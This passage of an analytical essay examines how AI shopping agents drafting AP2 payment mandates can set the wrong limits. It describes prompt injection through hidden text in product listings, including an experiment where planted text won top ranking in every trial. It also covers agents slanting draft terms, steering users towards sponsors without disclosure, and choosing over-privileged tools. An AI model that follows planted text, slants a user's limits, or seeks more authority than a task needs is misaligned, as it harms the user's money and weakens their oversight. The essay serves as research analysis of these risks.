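The separation isn't perfect, because AP2 allows a merchant to be its own payment processor. A hotel that processes its own payments could see the limits when it took the payment. By then it would have signed an order at a fixed price, so it couldn't raise the price of this stay, but it would know what to charge the guest next time.

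Version 0.2 added standard constraints for an amount range and a total budget, but it dropped version 0.1's standard field for refunds and has no standard constraint for cancellation. A merchant can still state its policy, as in the sneaker order, where the merchant's signed description includes "30-day returns". To require a refund policy, an agent would need a custom constraint, which the merchant's software might not recognise. An agent that drafts only with the standard constraints will always leave out the refund rule, however clearly the user asked for one.

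### How planted text reaches a draft

Outsiders can also cause errors in the draft through prompt injection, which means planting text that the agent reads and mistakes for instructions. A language model receives the user's request, the developer's instructions and the contents of web pages as one continuous text. It has learned to tell them apart fairly well, but nothing guarantees that it will. A sentence in a hotel listing addressed to shopping agents may therefore influence the agent as if the user had written it.

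This matters for drafting because agents often have to read material from strangers before they write the limits, even though AP2's outline of an unattended purchase places the conversation with merchants after the user's approval. An agent can't write "within one mile of the venue" without finding the venue, or set a realistic cap without checking prices. AP2's standard way of specifying goods also requires an identifier for each acceptable item, often the seller's own stock code, which the agent will usually have to get from the seller. Drafting without looking anything up would be safer, but the agent would have to guess what the market offers.

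For the hotel request, planted text could reach the agent in a listing, a guest review or an email about the conference. It could also have arrived weeks earlier. Huang and Huang (2025), in *Secure Use of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)*, warn that someone who corrupts an agent's memory of past purchases could mislead it about what the user wants now. Their analysis appeared on the website of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body.

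Merchants may have another chance to influence the limits after the user signs the mandate. If a merchant isn't sure it can meet the user's needs, AP2 lets it bring the user back to confirm the conditions of the purchase or supply more information. This helps guard against bad orders, but if the agent then rewrites the limits, it will have read whatever that merchant sent.

The results of planted instructions look like the errors in the first table, except that an attacker has chosen them. An honest agent can set a cap too low as easily as too high, but an attacker who sells hotel rooms would want a higher cap, a missing refund rule, or their own site on the list of sellers. The attacker doesn't need the agent to buy anything yet, because if the user signs the draft, the attacker can profit later from a purchase that passes every check.

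A false limit can also do more damage than a bad recommendation because it lasts. A user can ignore an odd product at the top of a list, but an open mandate applies until it expires, and AP2 allows one that the agent can reuse every month for a year. A cap that is $30 too high could then cost the user an extra $360.

### The basketball shoe experiment

Debi and colleagues tested planted text on a working AP2 system. They built four agents, one each for shopping, the merchant, the payment processor and the user's payment credentials, all running on Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash. Every trial began with the same request for a new pair of outdoor basketball shoes. They used synthetic data and kept the system isolated.

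In ten trials with clean product descriptions, the shopping agent never ranked an irrelevant product first. The researchers then acted as a dishonest merchant, who controls the text of a listing but has no access to signatures or payment systems. They hid an instruction in a product's description, and the agent ranked that product first in all ten trials.

In six of the ten, the ranking clearly conflicted with something the user wanted, such as a particular brand. The opening request doesn't name a brand, so this preference presumably came up in the agent's follow-up questions. In the other four, the planted product partly matched the request, so it's harder to tell how much the instruction contributed. In one trial, fragments of the hidden instruction appeared in the agent's output.

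The researchers also posed as a dishonest user and tried to obtain other customers' data. The system revealed the data in two of ten trials, which is alarming but has little to do with drafting mandates.

The ten-out-of-ten result comes from a small sample, and a standard 95 per cent confidence interval puts the true success rate anywhere from about 69 to 100 per cent. For the six clear conflicts, the interval runs from 26 to 88 per cent. These ranges apply only to this task, this model and similar attacks. The model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, was already in AP2's sample code in October 2025, and a newer one might do better.

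A more serious limitation is that the user in this system approves the intent mandate before the agent asks the merchant for products. The hidden instruction therefore reached the agent after the user had approved the limits. It affected which shoes the agent recommended, and the user still had to review and approve the order. Debi and colleagues describe the attack as manipulating how the agent constructs the mandate, which is fair for the later mandate covering a specific pair of shoes. They didn't test whether planted text can change the limits in an open mandate.

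Planted text can probably change the limits in a mandate too, since the model that ranks the products also writes the mandates, and a sentence in a listing was enough to override a brand preference. But it may succeed more or less often with limits than with brand preferences. A user's "$200" is in the conversation, which might make it hard to change. Planted text might change a list of sellers more easily if the user never mentioned one, because nothing in the conversation would contradict the change.

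A low success rate wouldn't solve the problem either. If a planted instruction works once in every thousand attempts and 200,000 agents read the listing, it would produce 200 false drafts, and the attacker would need to write it only once.

### What AP2 assumes about agents

AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that preventing prompt injection is infeasible, so the protocol treats every agent as a potential attacker. This is sensible for a payment system, because a protocol that depended on agents resisting every attack would fail as soon as one agent didn't.

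The document then lists threats under five headings:

- **Manipulated checkout:** someone reuses a mandate for a different order, or pairs it with a mandate it doesn't belong to.
- **Manipulated payment:** an agent alters a payment in transit, or requests one that differs from what the user approved.
- **Payment credential theft:** someone steals the user's payment credential and uses it elsewhere.
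- **Manipulated discovery:** planted text makes the shopping agent choose a malicious product or a poor deal.
- **Double spend:** an agent tries to use one open mandate to approve several orders.

None of these covers false limits in the draft. In the threats to checkout and payment, someone misuses a mandate or departs from it, and the defences check that later steps match what the user approved. Manipulated discovery is the most similar because it involves the same kind of planted text, but it concerns what the agent buys within the limits.

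Huang and Huang's main list of threats to version 0.1 has a similar gap. It includes forged signatures, altered mandates and users who deny having signed, and it gives signatures and audit logs as the defence against such denials. A user who complains that the agent wrote the wrong limits would be easy to mistake for one who denies having signed, because the signature is real and the mandate is unaltered.

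A second part of their analysis, on agents specifically, does mention planted instructions and misread requests. Their sample code against injection removes web formatting tags from what the user types. The code wouldn't affect a planted instruction in plain English, and it doesn't process the listings where such text is likely to be. They also report that AP2 cut fraud from 2.1 to 1.15 per cent in 10,000 simulated transactions, but they don't explain how the simulation worked, so the figures deserve little weight.

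AP2 addresses false limits, though not in its list of threats. For unattended purchases, the agent must repeat back its interpretation of what the user wants, and the user must approve it. The trusted surface must obtain informed consent. The protocol therefore relies on the user to recognise a false limit on a screen.

To prevent double spending, AP2 requires that receipts from merchants and payment processors be protected against tampering by the shopping agent's language model. It has no similar requirement for the user's original request, which would be the best evidence that a draft was wrong.

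### Who sets the worst case

AP2's general defense against planted text is to check the closed mandate, which ensures that "the worst-case financial and logical impacts are strictly bounded" even if the model chooses badly. For example, an agent that falls for a dishonest listing still can't spend more than the open mandate allows.

This reply works if the attack comes after the user has signed. Suppose the agent drafts a cap of $220 a night, the user approves it, and the agent then reads a listing containing a planted instruction to book a $900 suite. The credential provider compares the order with the mandate and refuses to release the payment credential. The user can lose at most $660 before taxes, or $759 with them, even if the attacker fully controls the agent.

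The same checks give much less protection if the agent reads the planted text before it drafts the mandate. Suppose the text leads the agent to write a cap of $400 a night and add the attacker's booking site to the permitted sellers. If the user signs, the checks will still enforce a strict limit, but that limit is now $1,200 before taxes and $1,380 with them. Any room on the attacker's site at $399 a night would comply.

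The reply therefore holds only if someone other than the suspect agent set the limits, or at least checked them. A defender of AP2 could say that the user did so by signing. This is partly right, because almost anyone would refuse to sign a cap of $40,000, so the attacker can't write any number they like. The worst case is the loosest draft that the user would sign without question. Its limits could be well above what the user wanted, depending on how carefully they read.

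Limits set outside the draft can help. The credential provider is responsible for restricting the payment credential, and AP2 allows any party, including the bank that issued the card, to challenge a transaction and make the user confirm it. A user could also set a spending limit in their banking app, outside the agent's control. An $800 limit would block the $1,380 booking whatever the mandate allowed, but not the non-refundable room above the nightclub, which costs about $756 with taxes.

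## The advantage of whoever writes the proposal

A draft can favour someone other than the user even if nobody has planted text in it and the agent has interpreted the request correctly. The agent's goal only has to differ slightly from the user's, for example by favouring a higher nightly cap. The user can refuse to sign, but then they have to start again or book the hotel themselves. If the agent can tell how bad a deal the user would accept to avoid this, it can propose terms nearly that bad.

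### Take it or leave it

The standard model of this advantage comes from local school budgets. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, describe an official, such as a school superintendent, who proposes a budget that residents accept or reject in a referendum. They call this official the agenda setter, and assume the following:

- Only the setter can make a proposal.
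- There is one vote. If the proposal fails, a fallback applies, such as last year's budget or no budget at all, and the setter can't change it.
- Each voter has an ideal level of spending and likes a budget less the further it is from that level.
- Voters choose whichever they prefer, the proposal or the fallback, and vote yes if they are indifferent.
- The setter knows what the voters want, and wants the largest budget that will pass.

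The setter's problem is then:

maximise E, subject to Σ b<sub>i</sub>(E) > 0.5n

Here E is the proposed spending, n is the number of voters, and b<sub>i</sub>(E) is 1 if voter i would vote yes and 0 otherwise. The setter could win with the budget that the middle voter likes best, but can ask for more because nobody offers a rival budget. The setter therefore proposes the most spending that a majority still prefers to the fallback, and the worse the fallback is, the higher that amount.

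Only the user votes on a mandate. Suppose the user's ideal cap is $200 a night, and each dollar above or below that lowers their satisfaction by one unit. Having no mandate lowers it by 120 units, because they would have to do the search themselves, so they will sign any cap from $80 to $320. An agent that prefers high caps proposes $320, and the user signs, although they end up no better off than if they had never used the agent.

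Most approval screens would presumably let the user change the figure, which Romer and Rosenthal's voters cannot do. Suppose the user loses 30 units by correcting the cap to $200, including the effort of working out what it should be. The user now picks whichever of three options has the smallest loss.

| Proposed cap | Cost of signing it | If the user can only sign or refuse | If the user can also edit |
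|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 0 | Signs | Signs |
| $230 | 30 | Signs | Signs |
| $260 | 60 | Signs | Changes it to $200 |
| $320 | 120 | Signs | Changes it to $200 |
| $350 | 150 | Refuses | Changes it to $200 |

The highest cap the agent can get accepted is now $230. In general, if x is the proposed cap, x* the user's ideal, R the cost of refusing and C the cost of editing, the user signs the draft unchanged when:

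|x − x*| ≤ min(R, C)

So the draft can differ from what the user wants by at most the smaller of the two costs. Over three nights, a nightly cap of $230 allows $90 more spending than the user wanted, while a cap of $320 allows $360 more.

The original hotel draft had a cap of $220. A user who wanted $200 would be right to sign it, because changing the cap would take more effort than the $20 difference was worth. The signature would show that the cap was within $30 of their ideal, but not whether the agent had rounded up innocently.

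An agent drafting a mandate with several clauses can slant each one by up to what the user would lose by editing it, as long as the total slant doesn't exceed what the user would lose by refusing the mandate. For example, it could slant five clauses by 24 units each. Correcting a clause would use up 30 units, so no single correction would be worthwhile, but together the five slants would take away all 120 units the user stood to gain from having a mandate.

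### Changing the fallback

A change in Oregon's law provides field evidence that the fallback matters. Before 1987, a school district whose budget vote failed often had to fall back on very low spending or none. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed such districts at least the previous year's budget in cash terms. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter?*, find that the safety net sharply limited the setter's ability to threaten voters into approving large budgets.

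The same approach could protect someone who uses an agent. If refusing a new draft left the user with an old mandate capped at $190, they would lose only 10 units by refusing, and the agent couldn't get more than $210 accepted. But an agent may have some control over the fallback, which Romer and Rosenthal's setter does not. It could deliver its draft an hour before a discount expires, when starting again would be expensive.

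The model also assumes knowledge that the agent may not have. An agent that guesses 120 units when the true cost of refusing is 90 will propose $320 and get nothing. Rosenthal (2012) himself describes the model in *The Setter Model* as imposing "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics, since its predictions depend on what everyone wants, what they know and which rules they follow. The $230 figure therefore illustrates how the costs interact and does not predict that real caps will be exactly $30 too high.

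Letting the setter make a series of proposals can make things much worse for voters. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models a setter who can make a new proposal after each vote, with whatever passed last as the new fallback. Under a condition on preferences that holds in many settings, the setter always ends up with her favourite outcome, whatever the original fallback was. This result for legislatures with several voters doesn't carry over to a single user who compares each new draft with the last, because that user can reject any change for the worse. The risk might be greater for a company where several managers vote on its agents' mandates.

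### When the user does not notice

These limits work only if the user sees the cap and knows what they would prefer. If they don't notice the cap, nothing restrains the agent, however little they would lose by refusing or editing it.

Suppose the agent gains one unit for every dollar above $200, and the user looks at the cap 80 per cent of the time. A safe proposal of $230 gains the agent 30 units. If the agent proposes $400, a user who looks will change it to $200, but one who doesn't will sign. The agent's average gain is then 20 per cent of 200, or 40 units, so it does better by gambling. The safe proposal is better only if the user checks more than 85 per cent of the time, or if the agent faces a large enough penalty, beyond the correction, when it is caught.

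*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains why even a sensible user might not check the agent's draft. It distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In its model, a boss can overrule a subordinate but may know much less about the options. An uninformed boss approves the subordinate's proposal because blindly picking another option would probably be worse. The subordinate then has real authority without formal authority.

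In simplified notation, the boss's expected payoff is:

pB + (1 − p)eαB − g(p)

Here B is the value to the boss of the best option, p is the chance that the boss becomes informed, and e is the chance that the subordinate does. The fraction α, which measures how closely their interests match, is the share of B that the boss gets, on average, from the subordinate's favourite option. The last term, g(p), is the boss's cost of becoming informed.

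Suppose the user researches the hotel market for one mandate in ten, the agent knows the market nine times in ten, and the agent's favourite mandate gives the user 80 per cent of the value of the best one. The user then gets about 75 per cent of the best possible value, not counting the effort of research. The agent gets its favourite mandate 81 per cent of the time, although the user holds every formal right to decide. A user who researched every mandate would get 100 per cent of the value, but for a $600 booking the research could easily take more effort than it was worth.

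So approving a draft without checking it can be rational if the agent's aims are close enough to the user's. Aghion and Tirole list conditions that give the subordinate more real authority, including an overloaded boss and an urgent decision. One of their examples is a thesis examiner who looks at the work only when the final documents arrive, and then has little choice but to accept it. A user with twenty mandates to approve before lunch is in a similar position.

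### Where an agent could get aims of its own

Training can bias the mandates an agent drafts. Suppose developers reward an agent for finished bookings, and it can finish 80 out of 100 with a $200 cap but 95 with a $250 cap. The training will favour the $250 cap even if nobody involved wanted users to spend more. Rewarding quick approval could similarly favour drafts that leave out anything the user might question, such as an awkward choice about refunds.

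*"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) applies this concern to agents that operate phones. Existing tests measure whether such an agent can get past a permission pop-up and finish its task, but not whether it should have granted the permission. Studies have found that people routinely grant apps more permissions than the apps need, and the paper suggests that models trained on human behaviour might pick up this habit.

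The agent's provider is a more familiar source of conflicting aims. It controls the agent's instructions, and it may earn commissions from sellers or sell advertising. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) note in *Just Ask for a Table* that Google brought advertising to its AI Overviews on desktop in May 2025 and that OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in January 2026. A provider that earned a percentage of each booking would have a reason to prefer high caps, whether or not it acted on that reason.

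The most speculative possibility is that a model acquires goals during training that nobody chose, and drafts mandates to serve them. Such a model might draft broad, long-lasting mandates because they would give it more room to pursue almost any goal. The experiments described below don't test this possibility.

Everitt and his co-authors offer a way to check a design for these problems before anyone trains the agent. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use causal influence diagrams, which are maps of cause and effect that mark the agent's decision and the score it is trying to maximise. An agent has an instrumental control incentive on something if influencing it is a useful means of raising the score. They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when it contains a path of this form:

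decision → X → score

An agent that drafts its user's mandate may be scored on how many bookings it finishes. The wording of the draft then affects the signed mandate, which affects the bookings and therefore the score, so the agent could have an incentive to influence the mandate. It has that incentive if it would benefit from choosing its wording purely for the effect on the mandate. It would benefit if looser limits let it finish more bookings.

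An agent whose only objective is the user's welfare also has a control incentive on the mandate, because a better mandate makes the user better off. So whether this incentive is a problem depends on what the score rewards and whether the mandate also affects the score through the user's judgment. If the agent gets credit whenever the user approves, anything that makes approval more likely raises the score, including leaving out the refund question.

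Everitt and colleagues suggest a remedy for a similar problem with systems that recommend posts. Designers could reward the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences, rather than for real clicks. The system would then gain nothing by changing the user's opinions. A developer could likewise score each draft mandate against a prediction of what the user wanted before seeing it, regardless of whether the user signed. But if the developer trained the prediction model on mandates that users had signed, its predictions would reflect the agent's past influence as well as what users originally wanted.

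The diagrams show which incentives are possible but not how strong they are. The formal definition applies to agents that maximise their score perfectly. Real agents don't, so they may never find an opportunity that the diagrams show.

### Experiments with sponsored products

Models readily favour a sponsor when their instructions suggest it. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, set up a flight-booking assistant whose operator earned commission from certain airlines. The instructions encouraged the model to favour those airlines but did not require it. The model could recommend a cheap flight or a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much.

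Of the 23 models tested, 18 recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83 per cent of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50 per cent, Gemini 3 Pro in 37 per cent and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28 per cent. On average, models recommended it to 64 per cent of users who seemed well off and 49 per cent of those who seemed poor.

In another experiment, the user asked for a specific flight from an airline that wasn't a sponsor. Many models brought up a sponsored alternative anyway, and when they did, they didn't disclose the sponsorship 65 per cent of the time on average. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, times or stopovers, so a user who checked those details would have found no errors.

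It's less clear that the commission itself drove these models' choices. When Wu and colleagues varied it between 1 and 20 per cent, most models responded less consistently to the commission than to the ticket's price relative to the user's wealth. This fits following a hint from the operator better than pursuing revenue, though some models already chose the sponsor so often that a higher commission could hardly increase the rate. The result for the user is the same either way, because the provider writes the hints.

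Maier and colleagues repeated the experiments on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and two older OpenAI models, and found the same overall pattern. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9 per cent of the time. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rate fell to 1.0 per cent. The exact rates deserve some caution, because they also found that details missing from the original write-up, such as how much text the grading model could produce, could each shift a result by tens of percentage points.

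People often go along with this kind of steering. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent readers to choose an e-book using either a search page or a chatbot. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, but most participants didn't know this.

| How the readers shopped | Chose a sponsored book |
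|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books listed first but described neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% |

Moving from search to chat made little difference by itself. The large increase came from telling the chatbot to persuade, and the labels didn't reduce it by a statistically significant amount.

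It's harder to say whether the readers were worse off. Salvi and colleagues offered each of them a dollar in place of the book, and those the chatbot had persuaded kept their books about as often as the rest. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share of readers keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) notes that choosing a sponsored product isn't the same as being worse off. It also examines whether a shopping agent could steer people through the questions it asks, which matters for drafting, but its tests use simulated shoppers.

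These studies show that models will steer users when an operator tells them to or hints at it, and that people often follow. The studies concern recommendations, but their findings extend fairly readily to a mandate's list of permitted sellers, since a provider could get its sponsors onto the list with the same sort of hint. Extending them to a nightly cap or an expiry date is harder, because the agent would have to work out for itself which limits suited the provider.

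### Asking for more authority than the task needs

Evidence that agents seek more authority than they need comes mostly from tests of how they choose tools. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models 544 tasks in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*. Each task came with six tools that could all do the job, but three carried more authority than it required. For example, an agent could look up a meeting with a tool that reads the calendar or with one that can also open the user's emails and files.

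Six of the models used an over-powerful tool in more than 30 per cent of tasks, and the worst did so in 64.9 per cent. GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet stayed below 10 per cent. Models used over-powerful tools more often when Yang and colleagues simulated temporary faults, such as connection errors, in the modest tools. GPT-5.2 chose an over-powerful tool straight away in only 5 tasks, but did so in another 13 after trying one modest tool and in 35 after trying two.

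An agent that drafts mandates could show the same pattern. If a hotel's software rejects a booking because of a temporary fault, the agent might ask the user for looser limits when it only needed to try again.

*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher rates. For each request, ten models had to pick the narrowest adequate "skill" (a packaged set of instructions for a type of task) from a library of twenty. They failed on 35.5 to 52.7 per cent of requests, nearly always by picking a skill that was too broad. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which did very well in Yang and colleagues' test, failed on 40.3 per cent.

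The difference probably comes from how the researchers built the tests. Yang and colleagues removed tasks whose wording made the powerful tools look better. Li and colleagues deliberately made broader options more convenient, for instance by requiring fewer details, and didn't tell the models to prefer narrow ones. In a second task, where a model must pick tools to carry out a given skill, they also counted any tool outside the smallest adequate set as excessive, even if it carried no extra power. The failure rates on that task, from 45.2 to 66.6 per cent, may therefore overstate the danger. But it is realistic to assume that broader options are more convenient in mandates, because a draft that allows any seller takes less work than one that lists the right sellers.

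In both studies the agent picks from tools it already has, whereas an agent that drafts a mandate asks a person for new authority. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) notes that an estimate of what a task requires can be too narrow or too broad, and that an agent's planner usually gets no signal when it asks for too much. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds that researchers have no agreed way to judge systems that grant authority task by task, and recommends measuring wrongly refused requests and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented. It is reasonable to guess that models which over-reach with tools also over-reach when they draft mandates, but these results don't establish it.

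### Why the problem may be smaller in practice

The setter's advantage disappears if the setter and the voter prefer the same outcome. An agent that prefers the same $200 cap as its user will propose $200, however bad refusal would be for the user. Some evidence suggests that training can bring agents closer to this. Yang and colleagues trained models to prefer less powerful tools and escalate only when necessary, which substantially reduced unnecessary use of powerful tools without much loss of general ability. They also found that ordinary safety training didn't reliably have this effect, so developers would have to train for it specifically.

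Instructions are less dependable. When Wu and colleagues told models to consider only the customer's interests, many recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more often, in many cases over 90 per cent of the time.

Competition can also reduce the advantage. Romer and Rosenthal's setter is powerful because nobody else can make a proposal. If the user could get a second draft from a rival agent for 10 units of effort, and the rival drafted honestly, the first agent couldn't get the user to accept more than $210. This may work well for an occasional hotel booking, but it would work less well for someone whose agent has learned their tastes over several years, because a rival would lack that knowledge. Competition also can't do much about a slant that users don't notice, since they would have no reason to ask for a second draft.

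A provider's concern for its reputation has the same weakness. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, only 22.3 per cent of readers reported any bias when the chatbot was openly persuading them, and 14.6 per cent when it hid the attempt. A single user can't tell whether a $220 cap is biased or just rounded, but someone who could compare thousands of drafts might. Under AP2, the company that supplies the payment credential receives the payment mandates, so it could notice if one provider's agents kept writing higher caps than another's for similar hotels. It would still need the original requests to know whether users had asked for the higher caps.

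## How the wording of a draft changes the reader's choice

A draft can be accurate in every line and still lead the user towards one answer. This is framing: wording, order, defaults or omissions that change a choice without stating anything false. Either of these sentences, for example, could describe the hotel draft's refund rule on the approval screen:

- "Your agent may book non-refundable rooms, which saves about $36 over three nights."
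- "If your plans change, you could lose the full cost of the stay, up to $759. A refundable room would cost about $36 more."

Both sentences are accurate if refundable rooms cost $12 more a night. They describe the same machine-readable mandate, so the bank and the hotel will check the same limits whichever one the user reads. But one presents the choice as taking a saving and the other as avoiding a loss. Neither mentions how likely the user is to cancel, which matters most. If a refundable booking returns all the money, it costs less on average once the chance of cancelling is above about 4.5 per cent.

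An agent could frame the rest of the draft in similar ways.

| Technique | In the hotel draft | What the user may do |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-filled value | The box for the nightly cap already contains $220 | Leave it alone |
| Anchor, a number that pulls later judgments towards it | The menu of possible caps runs up to $1,000 | Pick a higher cap than they would have typed |
| Order | A seller that pays commission comes first | Give that seller more attention |
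| Bundling | One button approves the sellers, the refund rule and the expiry date | Accept a clause they dislike to get the others |
| Missing alternative | The screen doesn't mention refundable rooms | Judge the refund rule without anything to compare it with |

### Pre-filled answers

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. Each dataset compared people who had to opt in to something with people who got it unless they opted out. Where the choice was yes or no, opt-out raised uptake by an average of 27 percentage points. If the effect were exactly the same for mandates, and 40 users in 100 would tick a box to allow non-refundable rooms, 67 would leave the box ticked when the agent had already ticked it.

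Across all the datasets, the effect had a Cohen's d of 0.68. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. At 0.68, the average person in the opt-out group scores higher than about 75 per cent of the opt-in group. The results varied a lot, though. Opt-out clearly raised uptake in 46 of the datasets, made no clear difference in ten and lowered uptake in two. Defaults had a stronger effect on consumer purchases than on other choices, perhaps because people hold those preferences less firmly.

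People might stick with a default because they take it as a recommendation, because changing it takes effort, or because it feels like what they already have. When Jachimowicz and colleagues had two coders rate each study on these explanations, defaults that looked like recommendations or like the status quo had larger effects. Effort made no detectable difference, although few of the studies varied how hard it was to switch. Users ask an agent for help because it has more information about hotels, so they are likely to read its $220 limit as a recommendation. If so, making the limit easy to edit won't remove the effect.

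Hurry seems to make defaults stronger. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) reports four experiments, including one on a nationally representative sample, in which defaults had a bigger advantage when people had little time to decide. With more time, the advantage was trivial or absent. A user who approves a mandate while boarding a train is therefore easier to steer with defaults than one who has time to read it at home.

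The 27-point figure compares two opposite defaults, so it doesn't show which one moved people from what they would have chosen without a default. *The Limits of Defaults* cites an organ donation experiment that also had a neutral version, in which people had to choose. In that version 79 per cent chose to donate, compared with 82 per cent when donating was the default and 42 per cent when not donating was the default. Most of the gap between the two defaults therefore came from making not donating the default.

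### A dispute about averages

A nudge changes how a choice is presented without changing the options or their prices, and defaults are one kind of nudge. In 2022, an analysis by Mertens and co-authors put the average effect of all nudges at d = 0.43. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*. When they corrected for the tendency of researchers and journals to publish successes and leave failures unpublished, the average fell to d = 0.04.

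For nudges that change the structure of a choice, such as defaults, their corrected average effect was 0.12, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.43. They call this evidence undecided. For nudges in finance, they found strong evidence that the average effect is zero, which is a reason to doubt that framing changes a spending limit. But the finance category covers many different techniques, and Data Colada, a blog on research methods, argues that averages across such different studies are meaningless.

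Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that an average near zero can hide large effects in both directions. In its reanalysis, the model behind the 0.04 figure also implies that true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.3. It calculates that the effects in the expected direction average 0.26. This is less impressive than it looks, because the average of only the positive values is always positive. A bell curve centred on zero with the same spread would give 0.24.

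The spread of effects matters more for mandates. An academic tests one or two wordings, but a provider with millions of users can test ten and keep whichever gets the most approvals. If the ten effects were random draws from a distribution with an average of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.3, the largest would average about 0.5, more than the original headline figure. This probably overstates what a provider could gain, since ten versions of one screen would differ less than studies of cafeterias and pension plans do. Still, a low average effect does little to protect users from a provider that can pick the most effective wording.

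### Limits on people's own spending

Gambling websites let customers cap their deposits. These caps are fairly similar to a mandate's spending limit because they are binding, they involve the customer's own money, and the company designs the screen where customers set them.

In early 2020 the Behavioural Insights Team, a British research organisation, ran a trial with the gambling company bet365. The team invited 45,000 customers who had no cap to set one, and 1,731 did. The company's normal menu offered amounts up to £100,000. The team randomly gave some customers a menu that stopped at £250, and others a blank box to type in. Every customer could still set a cap as high as £100,000.

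| Screen | Customers who set a cap | Median daily cap |
|---|---|---|
| Menu up to £100,000 | 604 | £14.30 |
| Menu up to £250 | 556 | £8.30 |
| Blank box | 571 | £7.10 |

After adjusting for a few very large caps, the team estimated that both new versions lowered the caps by about 45 per cent. Nobody had recommended a cap of £100,000 and hardly any of these customers can have wanted one, but the large numbers apparently made moderate ones seem small.

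The customers' actual deposits over the next 30 days were 4 per cent lower with the shorter menu and 18 per cent lower with the blank box, but neither difference was statistically significant. The trial may have been too small to detect a real difference. The caps may also have mattered little, because a gambler decides on each deposit separately and may never reach the cap. Under an open mandate the user makes no such later decision, so a loose cap could matter more, depending on how hard the agent tries to spend less than it's allowed.

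The same team later tested a pre-filled limit in *Can spending limits in a banking app support safer gambling?* (2023), where 6,049 British gamblers could limit their monthly gambling in a mock banking app. Those who saw an empty limit tool and used it set an average limit of £123. When the tool suggested £30, the average fell to about £91, largely because around one in three people kept the suggestion. Adding a message about how much the user would save in a year made no significant difference to the limits. The choices were hypothetical, so the bet365 trial deserves more weight.

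These results suggest that the numbers on an approval screen can shift a cap by a quarter to a half, at least for people without a firm figure in mind. The user who said "about $200 a night" had a figure in mind and would probably move less, but had no view on sellers or expiry dates.

### Order and missing alternatives

The order of options seems to have only a weak effect by itself. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20 per cent of the time. When sponsored books were at the top of a search page, people didn't pick them significantly more often than that. When they were listed first in a chat, people picked them 26.8 per cent of the time, which was significantly more than chance but not significantly more than with the search page.

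When Salvi and colleagues told the chatbots to persuade, the chatbots wrote an average of 67 more words about each sponsored book than about the others. They also described the other books flatly or added caveats to them, and these two tactics predicted a sponsored choice better than anything else the researchers measured, including praise tailored to the reader. The chatbots chose their own tactics in each conversation, so this is a correlation and may partly reflect which readers were easier to persuade.

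An agent drafting a mandate can go further and leave out the alternatives. If it describes the three sellers it has chosen as "trusted booking sites" and names no others, the draft doesn't give the user a fourth site to ask about. None of these experiments tested the effect of omitting an alternative or bundling clauses in a document that people had to approve.

### Writing with an opinionated assistant

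In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an AI assistant set up to argue for or against. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that people who used the biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it as people who wrote alone. They were also more likely to hold that opinion in a survey afterwards.

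Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others published a larger follow-up in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Dolan (2026) describes its two experiments in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In one, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. As they typed, some saw suggested phrases in favour of testing, which they could accept by pressing tab. Their opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to the suggested view, on a five-point scale, than those of people who wrote unaided. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30 per cent who accepted no suggestions.

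The other experiment tracked 1,097 people whose opinions the researchers had measured weeks earlier. They wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those who had the assistant again moved towards its side, unlike those who wrote without it. Most of them denied that it had influenced them. About three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

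These findings are about attitudes, so they apply only loosely to mandates. A half-point shift on a scale from "no" to "yes" doesn't convert into dollars a night. The participants also gave up nothing by changing their minds, whereas a user who accepts a higher cap may have to pay more. And the study measured only short-term effects. But people probably feel more strongly about the death penalty than about which booking site an agent uses, so those preferences about booking may be easier to shift.

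Another group in the standardised-testing experiment read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing, and this had a weaker effect than seeing them while typing. Reading a finished draft on an approval screen is more like reading the list, so the stronger effect is more likely to appear earlier, while the user is still working out the request with the agent, or when the user edits the draft with the agent's suggestions.

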